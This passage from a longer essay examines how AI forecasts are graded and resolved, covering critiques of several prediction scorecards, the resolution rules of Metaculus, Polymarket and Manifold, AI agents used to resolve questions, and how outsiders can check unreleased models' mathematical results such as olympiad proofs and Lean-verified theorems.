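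These rates don't show how good the forecasters are, because the predictions carry no probabilities. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of their predictions are about unlikely events. Some are, but the hits also include predictions that Nvidia's challengers would make no meaningful dent in its position and that global AI governance would make limited progress, both of which many people would have considered likely.

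The written justifications let a reader check the authors' work. They are all in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, and at least three of the hits there look too generous:

- The authors predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their evidence is a model with 89.53% accuracy and about a fifth of the parameters.
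- They predicted that a leading language model would be trained on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla. Their evidence is a reported figure for GPT-4 that comes to 9.3 times as much.
- They predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the main American chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. Their evidence is one song that "already did this" and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

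Under the scorecard's definition, a prediction is a partial if the outcome approached the threshold but did not cross it. Reclassifying these three hits as partials lowers the strict rate from 48% to 43% and the half-credit rate from 57% to 55%. These changes are fairly small, and a reader can check them using only the scorecard.

Its standard of evidence is less consistent. It counted a prediction about GPT-4's training data as a hit based on an unofficial report. It counted the prediction that DeepMind would train a particular kind of model with ten billion parameters as a miss because there was "no publicly disclosed research along these lines". DeepMind could have trained one without announcing it, so the miss shows only that no such model was publicly known.

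Some predictions were also graded "partial" before their outcomes were known. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026, and graded this as partial before the November vote. *The Calls We Got Right*, from the same report, lists the prediction among the successes. In 2024, the report gave a partial grade to a prediction that an AI media company would be investigated over its part in that year's election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." The accurate grade in both cases was "open" until the results were known.

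### What Cotra documented and what she inferred

Cotra's August review on Planned Obsolescence covered ten tasks, including the birthday party. She had given five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. Her verdicts are based on very different kinds of evidence.

| Task | Chance given | August verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | 80% | Done | Completed games, plus an inferred comparison with a child |
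| Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not yet | Results of one project |
| Plan a child's party | 80% | Unclear | Inference |
| Plan a wedding | 20% | Not yet | Inference from the lack of reports |
| Make a coherent 4-minute video | 80% | Not yet, but close | The best examples found fell short |
| Make a festival-quality short film | 20% | Not yet | Inference |
| Make a cheap visual novel | 80% | Probably done | Sellers' descriptions and inference |
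| Make an excellent 10-hour text game | 20% | Not yet | Opinion of two AI models |
| Solve the hardest olympiad problem | 80% | Done | Published scores |
| Write a paper for a top mathematics journal | 20% | Beaten "in spirit" | Checked proofs, but no such paper |

Her wording can confuse a reader who skims, because she calls a prediction "falsified" once AIs have done the task, even when she had predicted that they would.

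The Pokémon verdict combines facts with an estimate. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps, and Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. It is harder to say whether that is as good as a ten-year-old would do. Cotra thinks the fairest comparison is how much computation each needs, and she roughly estimates that a child's brain uses far more than the model does. Someone who compared wrong turns instead might reach a different verdict.

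For the visual novel (a simple choose-your-own-adventure game), Sol and Fable pointed to games that sellers advertise as made almost entirely with AI. Cotra suspects people did more of the work than her one-paragraph prompt allows. She still thinks AI could probably meet her criteria with a good harness, but this is a judgment about what AI could do, since she doesn't name a game it has made this way.

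The mathematics prediction is the most disputable. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. But the task was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference could publish, and several people told Cotra that agents couldn't explain their research well enough to do that. She accepted that this made the prediction ambiguous, but felt it was beaten "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics itself. A grader should follow the published wording and answer "not yet", because readers in January couldn't know which half of the task she cared about.

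If both of these generous verdicts still stood at the deadline, Cotra's Brier penalties would be 0.04 for the visual novel and 0.64 for the paper. A strict grader who rejected both would swap the two penalties, leaving the total at 0.68. But only the generous verdicts make AI look faster than she expected. Cotra concludes from the ten tasks that AI is reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, and that conclusion depends on the inferred verdicts much more than her score does.

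### Who gets onto the list

Jessica Taylor reviews AI predictions once a year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025, including one of her own. It rates ten as false or probably false, one as partly correct and one as correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, who predicted that no system would solve more than four tasks on a list he had agreed on with another forecaster.

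Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and says its main bias is that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive. People who expected an ordinary year mostly had no reason to announce it, so the list doesn't show that forecasters in general expected too much of AI.

Taylor's verdicts are short, and some are easier to check than others. For a prediction that AI would score 75% on a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, she gives the best actual score, 37.2%. Four verdicts are just the word "False". She also marks Amodei's prediction about code as false "in the relevant sense". She adds that the number of lines isn't a relevant metric, but doesn't say which measure she would accept. Greenblatt also judged the prediction false, but did so by estimating the share of lines.

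A one-word verdict also doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. One person on the list gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have human-level AI by the end of the year. Both predictions get "False", though the Brier penalty for the 60% forecast is only 0.36.

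Taylor's own entry was too pessimistic about AI's progress, as she acknowledged. She had doubted that AI would learn to solve certain word puzzles. The same post records dozens of predictions about 2026 and later, which will make a better test because she chose them before anyone knew the outcomes.

### "He got it all right"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay describing how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. Its reputation helped *AI 2027*, on which he was lead author, find an audience. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander sums up the earlier essay with "He got it all right", then immediately adds "not literally all" and lists exceptions: America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as predicted, AI mastered the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025,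 and the expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Alexander had helped to write and publicise *AI 2027*, so he had an interest in Kokotajlo's record.

A more systematic review, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), splits the essay's account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims and rates 19 totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 totally incorrect. Counting only the totally correct claims, the success rate was 54% overall, and it fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. Like Alexander, the reviewer found this impressive, since Kokotajlo had offered one possible story rather than firm predictions. However, a fifth of the claims were wrong, so "all right" is a poor summary of the record.

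The 54% figure is also imprecise. The reviewer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. Several scores changed after the reviewer showed them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, who didn't check them all. The printed totals for ambiguous and incorrect claims are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The stated average for correctness is 1.43 out of 2, but the counts give 1.34.

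Kokotajlo went over the essay himself in an interview with Clara Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He admitted that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories and had wrongly expected AI assistants to play video games with their users. He had also predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The 2025 reviewer listed this among the essay's most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because some bigger models did appear, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

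The propaganda prediction is harder to grade. Kokotajlo first told Collier that he had basically missed it, but later in the conversation he said that AI propaganda might be exactly as influential as he had predicted without anyone realising it, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. A grader can judge the parts of the prediction separately. The essay also describes political groups moving to separate versions of the internet, which would be visible to everyone and mostly hasn't happened, so that part is false. The part about hidden influence should stay open.

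### AI models as assistants

The reviewer of the 2021 essay also tested an AI grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, without web access. Its correctness scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed from the reviewer's by 0.75 on average, which is too much for it to be a useful grader. It even graded a prediction about 2030. It was better at finding predictions in the text. The reviewer accepted 23 of the 29 it listed, including two the reviewer had overlooked.

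Some reviewers now leave most of the work to newer AI models that can search the web. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay from 2024 predicting human-level AI by 2027. Claude did the substantive analysis and Google's Gemini criticised that analysis in two rounds, while the human author supplied the prompts and the framing. A second model may catch unsupported claims, but it is less likely to catch a missing source if both models rely on similar searches.

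What a reviewer asks a model for matters as much as which model she uses. In Cotra's review, Fable's first answer was that AI could already make the four-minute video, and several startups advertise products that seem to do that. When Cotra told the models to find the best specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for examples let her judge the claim about the products for herself.

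In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt had three AI assistants grade his predictions. He published the prompt, which is good practice because others can run it again. But he asked only for a grade and at most two sentences, and didn't define the grades. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to his prediction that Google would lead in AI video and in building virtual worlds. That could mean the prediction was mostly true, or that it was probably entirely true. Cotra noted the setting she used for each model, including that Sol ran on its fastest setting for part of the conversation because of a payment problem. Anyone repeating her review would need to know these details.

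### What a reader needs to redo a grade

The reviews differ in how much of the work a reader could repeat.

| Review | Who graded | Evidence shown | Unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's essay | The forecaster | Named products, many links | "Essentially" or "partially" correct |
| *Assessing Kurzweil* | Volunteers | Ratings and instructions | A separate category, just over 10% |
| State of AI Report | The forecasters | One line for each verdict | Partial, worth half in one of two rates |
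| Cotra's review | The forecaster, with two AI models | Varies by task | Left unclear, or judged by what she had meant |
| *2025 in AI predictions* | Mostly an outsider | A short comment or none | Hedged verdicts, no total |
| *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* | An outsider | A spreadsheet of scores | One point out of two |

Readers need a prediction's original wording, because small changes can make it easier or harder to meet. In the January version on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's Slay the Spire task was to match a top player. In the August version, it was to match a top player who has been playing for 50 hours, which is easier. AI fell short of both, but by December the difference could decide the verdict. The State of AI Report broke its own rule in a similar way. It acknowledges in a note on its scorecard that the 2024 edition broadened a prediction that a large AI company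 would acquire a chip company to "acquires or builds". It graded the prediction a hit, partly because big cloud companies were designing their own chips, which could count only under the broader wording.

Sources need dates and enough detail for someone to replace them. The State of AI report gives two different reasons for marking correct its prediction that alignment organisations (groups working to make AI do what people intend) would receive over $100 million within a year. One is an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, and the other is $450 million that Anthropic raised in May 2023. The dates show that both fall within the year. Both reasons assume that Anthropic, which sells AI models, is a dedicated alignment organisation, so a reader who disagrees can reject the result.

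Even when a grade is right, published sources also let readers correct the evidence behind it. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. The reviewer first compared this figure with a DeepSeek model that used about a fourteenth as many. After a commenter suggested xAI's Grok-2, at 3 × 10^25, the reviewer updated the spreadsheet.

Finally, a review should list the predictions it left out and why. State of AI makes this easy by listing all 78 of its predictions, including the nine still open. It is harder with an essay or a year of interviews, because the reviewer has to decide what counts as a prediction. If reviewers extract the list before looking up any outcomes, and publish it with the rejected candidates, they can't quietly drop the embarrassing ones.

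## What do forecasting platforms do when public sources are silent or disagree?

A forecasting platform writes its questions, and the rules for deciding them, before anyone knows the answers, so it doesn't have to pick predictions out of an essay years later, as reviewers do. But it can't foresee which sources will exist at the deadline, so it also needs a rule for questions where those sources lack the answer or contradict each other.

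### How Metaculus closes a question

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a public question. They start from the written resolution criteria. Each question also has a background section that gives forecasters context, but administrators follow the criteria if the two conflict.

If the source named in the criteria has become defunct, obsolete or inadequate, the administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* explains that a question is about the true answer by default, and about what the source publishes only if the question's author says so.

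When no source settles a question, the administrators can close it without scoring it. They resolve it as Ambiguous if the facts are unclear because reports conflict or the available material doesn't give the answer. They annul it if the facts are clear but the question is faulty, for example because its criteria don't cover what happened. Until April 2023, Metaculus called both outcomes Ambiguous.

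Ambiguous resolution and annulment overlap when a company stops publishing something. Metaculus lists a source that is no longer available as a reason to resolve a question as Ambiguous, and a mistaken assumption that an organisation would provide information as a reason to annul it. The survey's organisers resolved the question about OpenAI's abolished persuasion category as ambiguous, but Metaculus would probably annul it, since nobody doubts what OpenAI did. The forecaster goes unscored either way, but the label is still useful to later readers because new evidence might settle an ambiguous question and can't fix a faulty one.

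Metaculus sometimes changes a resolution that was wrong "given the information available at the time". This wording is awkward for AI forecasts. Suppose administrators resolve a question as No in January, and in June a company reveals that the event had happened the previous autumn. The resolution was correct given the information available in January, so the rule gives no clear reason to reopen the question, though Metaculus keeps some discretion.

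### Questions with no route to No

Some questions can resolve as Yes but have no clear way to resolve as No. For example, a question might ask whether, by the end of 2026, any AI company is secretly using an unreleased model that makes its research 50% faster, as Agent-1 does in *AI 2027*. A leak or an announcement could establish a Yes. But outsiders can't check every company, so without either, a careful administrator would have to close the question without scoring it.

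Metaculus warns that such questions are biased and create bad incentives, and the Brier score shows why. A forecaster who believes p and states q normally expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The second term is the penalty if the answer is No. If the question never resolves as No, that term disappears and only p(1 − q)² remains. This is zero when q is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes, so someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of a leak does best by answering 100%.

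A question's creator can exploit the same gap. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* gives the example of a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas. The creator bets everything on Yes and collects if they arrive. If they don't, the creator cancels the market, citing concerns about fairness, and everyone's stake is returned.

Metaculus accepts questions that are tilted towards No, as long as there is a clear mechanism for each answer. If public sources might stay silent, a question writer can add a default, such as "resolves No unless a credible report appears by 31 March 2027". The question can then always resolve, but the answer also depends on disclosure. If forecasters see a 40% chance that a secret model exists, and a 25% chance that a report would appear in time if it did, they should answer 10%. A reader who doesn't know about the default might mistake that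 10% for the chance that the model exists.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend what Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. One of Metaculus' examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators didn't supply, because it is unclear how to define an AI's goal or tell one goal from another.

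The question about the secret model could pass this test if its author defined "50% faster" well enough, because a clairvoyant could see inside the company. An administrator can't, so the Metaculus guidelines also ask for reliable, publicly available sources. Unless a question is important enough to justify more work, Metaculus rejects it if staff would need more than about 15 minutes to resolve it, which is too little time to investigate a company's unreleased models.

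### "Devised, tested, and publicly announced"

Another way to avoid the problem is to make publicity part of the event from the start. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) does this in its full title, which ends "devised, tested, and publicly announced". To count, a single unified system must be able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test by text, image and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it
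- assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, when it has suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on a benchmark of questions from many fields of expertise
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question that is meant to use the same criteria, gives the resolution rules. The question resolves on the first of three events: someone demonstrates a system that does all four things, the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can do them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decides by majority vote.

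A developer's statement is therefore enough, even if no outsider has run the tests. The statement must be confident and credible, which rules out vague hints and may rule out claims from a company with a record of exaggeration. But the criteria don't define either word, so Metaculus has to judge whether a statement qualifies.

The correct answer to Metaculus's AGI question is the date on which the system and its capabilities are first described in public. If a company built such a system in 2029 and described it in 2031, the correct forecast would be 2031. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of the page from March 2026, when about 1,800 people had forecast and the combined estimate was September 2032. This estimates when the public will hear about the system, so anyone who wants to know when it will exist has to subtract the time they expect it to be kept secret. A month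 or two of secrecy would hardly matter for an event more than six years away, but the two dates would be very different if a company kept its best model secret for years.

Manifold's copy requires both the 90% average and at least 75% on every subject in the benchmark, while the March 2026 copy requires only the average. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would meet the March 2026 version but not Manifold's. A grader should therefore use the wording in effect when the forecaster answered.

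### Questions about what companies claim

A question can also ask only about a lab's announcement, not about the AI system itself. RyanBeck (2024) asked Metaculus forecasters, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that is as capable as a person at most intellectual work. By November 2025 the forecast was 1%. Metaculus' version with the same title, for a tournament between AI forecasters, resolved as No.

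The question would have resolved Yes on a false claim of AGI, and No if a developer had built AGI but kept it secret. It is easy to grade because the evidence is a public statement, so the grader doesn't have to decide what counts as AGI. But a forecaster who knows little about AI can do very well on it by knowing how cautious companies are about using the term.

Metaculus' checklist advises against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words. Public figures under pressure tend to soften what they say, which leads to arguments about whether a statement counts. One example it gives of a poor question is asking when the losing candidate in an American presidential election will concede. The checklist makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, but AGI is not such a term.

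Companies may also have reasons to use the word "AGI" that have nothing to do with their technology. In the comments on Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, traders discussed an article suggesting that OpenAI executives might hint at AGI to get out of a contract. One thought such a hint obviously shouldn't count. Another complained that the wording would allow a Yes even if the consensus was that OpenAI had no AGI. The market's creator had deleted their account, so the traders didn't know who would interpret the rules or how literally. If the question is only about claims, the motive is irrelevant and the complaint fails. The traders disagreed because some of them thought they were betting on whether OpenAI actually had AGI.

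Other platforms have rules about who must make a statement and what it must say. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* requires a formal government announcement that uses the term "AGI" or spells it out. "OpenAI has achieved AGI" would count if an American official said it, but not if OpenAI did. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a market listed on the site of a crypto wallet, accepts a statement from any company, public or private, but the company must say outright that it has achieved AGI, not something "AGI-like" or "near-AGI". Traders there have put the chance of such a statement before 2030 at 71%, but this price is poor evidence about the technology because one start-up's exaggerated claim might be enough to resolve the question.

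A remark from September 2026 shows how much these rules exclude. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" in reference to OpenAI's Astra. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang isn't a government official, so his post wouldn't count for RAND. It doesn't seem to meet the rule on Solflare either, because he didn't claim that Nvidia had developed AGI. It also doesn't settle Metaculus' question from 2020, because Huang didn't develop Astra and didn't mention the four tests.

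The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The first forecast is about one company's announcement and the second is about the technology, so a grader can't use the outcome of one to grade the other.

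Manifold's *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025* asked whether the public would learn by the end of 2025 that a major AI company had believed, before October 2023, that it had AGI internally. A Yes required both that a company had believed this and that the belief became public. At one point traders gave this a 5% chance. That could mean a 10% chance that a company believed it and a 50% chance that the belief would come out if so, or the other way round. A No at the deadline wouldn't distinguish between these, because the question would resolve No whether a company had kept such a belief secret or no company had held it.

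### A named source or a consensus of reports

On Polymarket, people bet real money, and a winning share pays $1. Each market has rules that specify the source, the end date and how to treat edge cases. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding Resolution Criteria*, a guide for traders that is separate from the official documentation, describes two main ways to reach an answer.

Some markets resolve from a named source. A market on the temperature at London City Airport, for example, uses one weather site's page for that station. News reports don't count unless the rules allow them, though an archived or equivalent page may replace the source if it becomes unavailable. Markets on broader questions use a "consensus of credible reporting", which means reports from several independent and credible news organisations. Some markets allow both.

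The reports must be independent, so articles that only repeat Axios's story on OpenAI's revenue wouldn't count as a consensus. News organisations also can't reach a consensus about an unreleased model, because none of them has been able to investigate it.

Polymarket's *Resolution* explains that anyone can propose or dispute an outcome. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which holders of a digital token settle disputes. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposed answer stands. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) explains that UMA treats unchallenged answers as correct by default. An unchallenged answer to an obscure question is therefore weak evidence, because perhaps nobody checked it.

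If someone does object, the token holders discuss the case and vote. Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* lists their options as No, Yes, "Unknown / 50-50" and "Too Early". *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* adds that voting takes 48 to 96 hours, that voters commit to an answer before revealing it, and that those who vote incorrectly lose part of their stake. These penalties are meant to encourage honesty, but if the vote itself determines which answer is correct, they also encourage voters to guess what the majority will say.

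Polymarket strongly influences that guess. According to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA*, the company issues clarifications before or during disputes, and voters usually treat them as authoritative. Traders can't rely on the company's social media posts in the same way. In one market, an official clarification contradicted an earlier post, and people who had bet because of the post lost money.

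The vote doesn't always match the facts. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) warns that large token holders can sway results. It also gives an example of a mismatch caused by the market's design. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, but the market could pay out on only one of them. Metaculus would probably have annulled such a question.

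The 50-50 option is Polymarket's alternative to leaving a question unscored, and it affects prices well before the deadline. Suppose traders expect a 40% chance that the evidence on some AI question will be too thin to decide, in which case each share pays 50 cents. If the evidence does turn out to be clear, they expect a Yes 10% of the time. A Yes share is then worth

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 cents

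A reader would take this price to mean that the event has a 26% chance of happening, but more than three quarters of the price comes from the expected lack of evidence.

### Panels of people

Some questions need a person to decide them, and it helps to choose that person early. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that near the deadline it was unclear what "restaurant" or "regularly sells" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute and define the terms when each definition already favoured one side.

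Platforms have tried to plan for questions that public sources don't settle. The founders of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council wanted a group of AI researchers to decide counterfactual questions, which ask what an AI could have done if someone had tried. On one reading, Cotra's birthday party question is counterfactual. No publication will answer it, so the council can only give its judgment, which outsiders can't assess without knowing the reasons.

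Sometimes an experiment can replace the judgment. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on a bet about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. One trader argued that it would be fair to test a new model on the most recent olympiad afterwards, provided the model hadn't seen the problems. This works for mathematics problems because they stay the same and anyone can check the answers. It is less useful for a question about a wedding, and impossible for a model that its developer never releases.

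Metaculus appoints Resolution Councils for questions it thinks could be in the platform's top 1% by impact. A council has one or more members, identified in the resolution criteria, who choose the answer that best fits the question. Metaculus' description of the councils doesn't restrict them to public evidence or require them to publish reasons, so a member who had seen a company's confidential results could use them without telling anyone.

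The same is true of the committee for the general AI question. A further problem is that the question's author has one of the three votes and chooses the other two members. In its guidelines, Metaculus now tells writers not to give authors any authority over resolution. The committee's one safeguard against secrecy is that the date still depends on a public description of the system, so readers could at least compare the verdict with that description.

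The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel of AI experts to forecast whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, with AGI defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 80% that this will happen before 2100. Counting the panelists' votes gives a definite answer even if companies disclose nothing. But the count alone doesn't show whether panelists relied on benchmarks, news or private conversations. If most of them have read the same company announcement, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that announcement.

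### Letting AI agents resolve questions

Human checking is slow. The expert who checked 100 questions for Bosse and colleagues averaged 13 minutes per question with AI assistance, and took up to 55 minutes on the hardest. At the average rate, checking all 1,499 of their questions would have taken about 325 hours.

Their system avoids much of the difficulty by choosing questions that should be easy to resolve. It started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, which AI agents turned into 14,073 draft questions with resolution criteria. Other agents then rated each draft. The system kept only drafts that received the top rating for quality and for clarity, and a "very certainly yes" on whether an agent could resolve them automatically. After it removed duplicates, about one in nine drafts remained.

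Bosse and colleagues report that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous. This figure comes from the same check of 100 questions as the system's accuracy of about 95%. The expert annulled three of the 100, and Bosse and colleagues applied a standard correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary case of each kind:

(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9% in need of annulment

They compare the 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus. Their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes 8%, so the two may be equally good. The questions also differ in subject, as none of their twelve topics was AI. Metaculus may well have a higher rate because it accepts harder questions.

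The system also seems to miss most questions that lack the data needed to decide them, a weakness that matters a great deal for AI forecasts and that the average accuracy hides. The expert annulled three questions, all for this reason. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources didn't publish the figures for the other two. The system recognised only one of the three. Three cases are few, but the totals for the whole set look similar. If 3.9% of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, the system should have annulled about 58, but it annulled five.

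The agents also had trouble proving that obscure events had not happened. One question asked whether the American sanctions office would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its list under certain orders. The Gemini agents wrongly answered No because they found no search results about such additions, although the office's own database had the answer.

Another question depended on what a government page listed during a particular period. Gemini looked at the current page and relied on its "last updated" date. Depending on its instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies from the right dates.

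*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* favours having language models handle the ordinary cases and pass the ambiguous ones to people. With Bosse and colleagues' system, checking only the 131 questions on which the agents disagreed would take a person about 28 hours. This would catch some errors, but it would miss any mistake that all the agents make, as they seem to have done with the sanctions list. For questions about events inside AI companies, it would be safer to have a person check every No based on an absence of reports, even when the agents agree.

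## Can private evidence be checked without being published?

Searching harder won't help a person or an AI agent find evidence kept inside a company, but the company can let outsiders check a claim without publishing everything behind it. It can publish a private model's outputs, admit an inspector, or file reports required by law, though each of these confirms only part of the claim.

### Olympiad medals for unreleased models

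In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model wasn't available to the public, and the blog post *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* asked how outsiders could evaluate the claim.

Part of the answer was that OpenAI published the model's proofs. The model had solved five of the six problems and given no answer to the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42. Three former medallists had marked the work for OpenAI. Google DeepMind then announced the same score for a version of Gemini, whose work had been marked by the olympiad's own coordinators. That is better evidence because DeepMind didn't choose the markers, but only modestly better, since any mathematician who doubted OpenAI's markers could mark the published proofs again.

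Neither marking shows how the companies produced the proofs. The olympiad's president said that the organisers couldn't validate how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. A company could have run its model a thousand times and asked a mathematician to pick the best attempt, and the coordinators would have seen the same proofs. The published proofs are enough to grade a forecast that a company would produce gold-medal answers in 2025, but grading a forecast that a model would do so unaided still requires trusting the company, whether DeepMind or OpenAI.

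Outsiders can at least stop a company from choosing its own questions. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. The rules forbid human mathematical input, according to the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, but the organisers can't easily enforce this when a developer runs its own private model. Marking is also harder than at an olympiad. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

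A correct proof may also not be new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the reply of Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems. He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing research he had missed. Checking the proofs would not have exposed this mistake, because finding it required knowing what "open" meant on the site.

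### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Some of OpenAI's later results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The theorem and its proof are both code, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The only ways to skip a step are to mark the gap with the keyword `sorry` or to add an assumption as an axiom, and readers can look for both. Anyone can download the code and run the check again without access to the secret model that wrote the proof.

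A reader still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one people wanted to prove, which is easiest when the statement is short. One of OpenAI's results from October 2026 concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's theorem is weaker and rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's shared library, which makes it hard to rig. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

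The written paper needs its own check, because a valid Lean proof can accompany a faulty paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked Astra to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation and produced code that passed the check. The theorem is true and the code is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

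Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written paper and the Lean code for a proof OpenAI announced in September 2026. The result is that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. One estimate in the paper uses four more derivatives of a function than the quantity it bounds. The closest estimate in the code uses five more, so it is weaker and doesn't confirm the paper's estimate. For another estimate, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

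This probably doesn't overturn the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution to the problem from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

A forecast that AI would solve the problem can therefore resolve yes on the Lean code, once experts have confirmed the formal statement. A forecast that AI would write a good paper about it, such as Cotra's prediction about a top mathematics journal, needs other evidence. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved, but said that as a journal editor he would have put the paper in the bin.

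### 722 manuscripts and 4,000 problems

That paper was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The same unreleased model produced them and the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts belong to 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so 722 is not the number of problems solved.

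Nor is 372, strictly speaking. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% have a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so its success rate could be any of these:

- 372/4,000 = 9.3% if every published family counts
- 234/4,000 = 5.9% if only claimed full solutions count
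- 156/4,000 = 3.9% if only results with a complete Lean proof count

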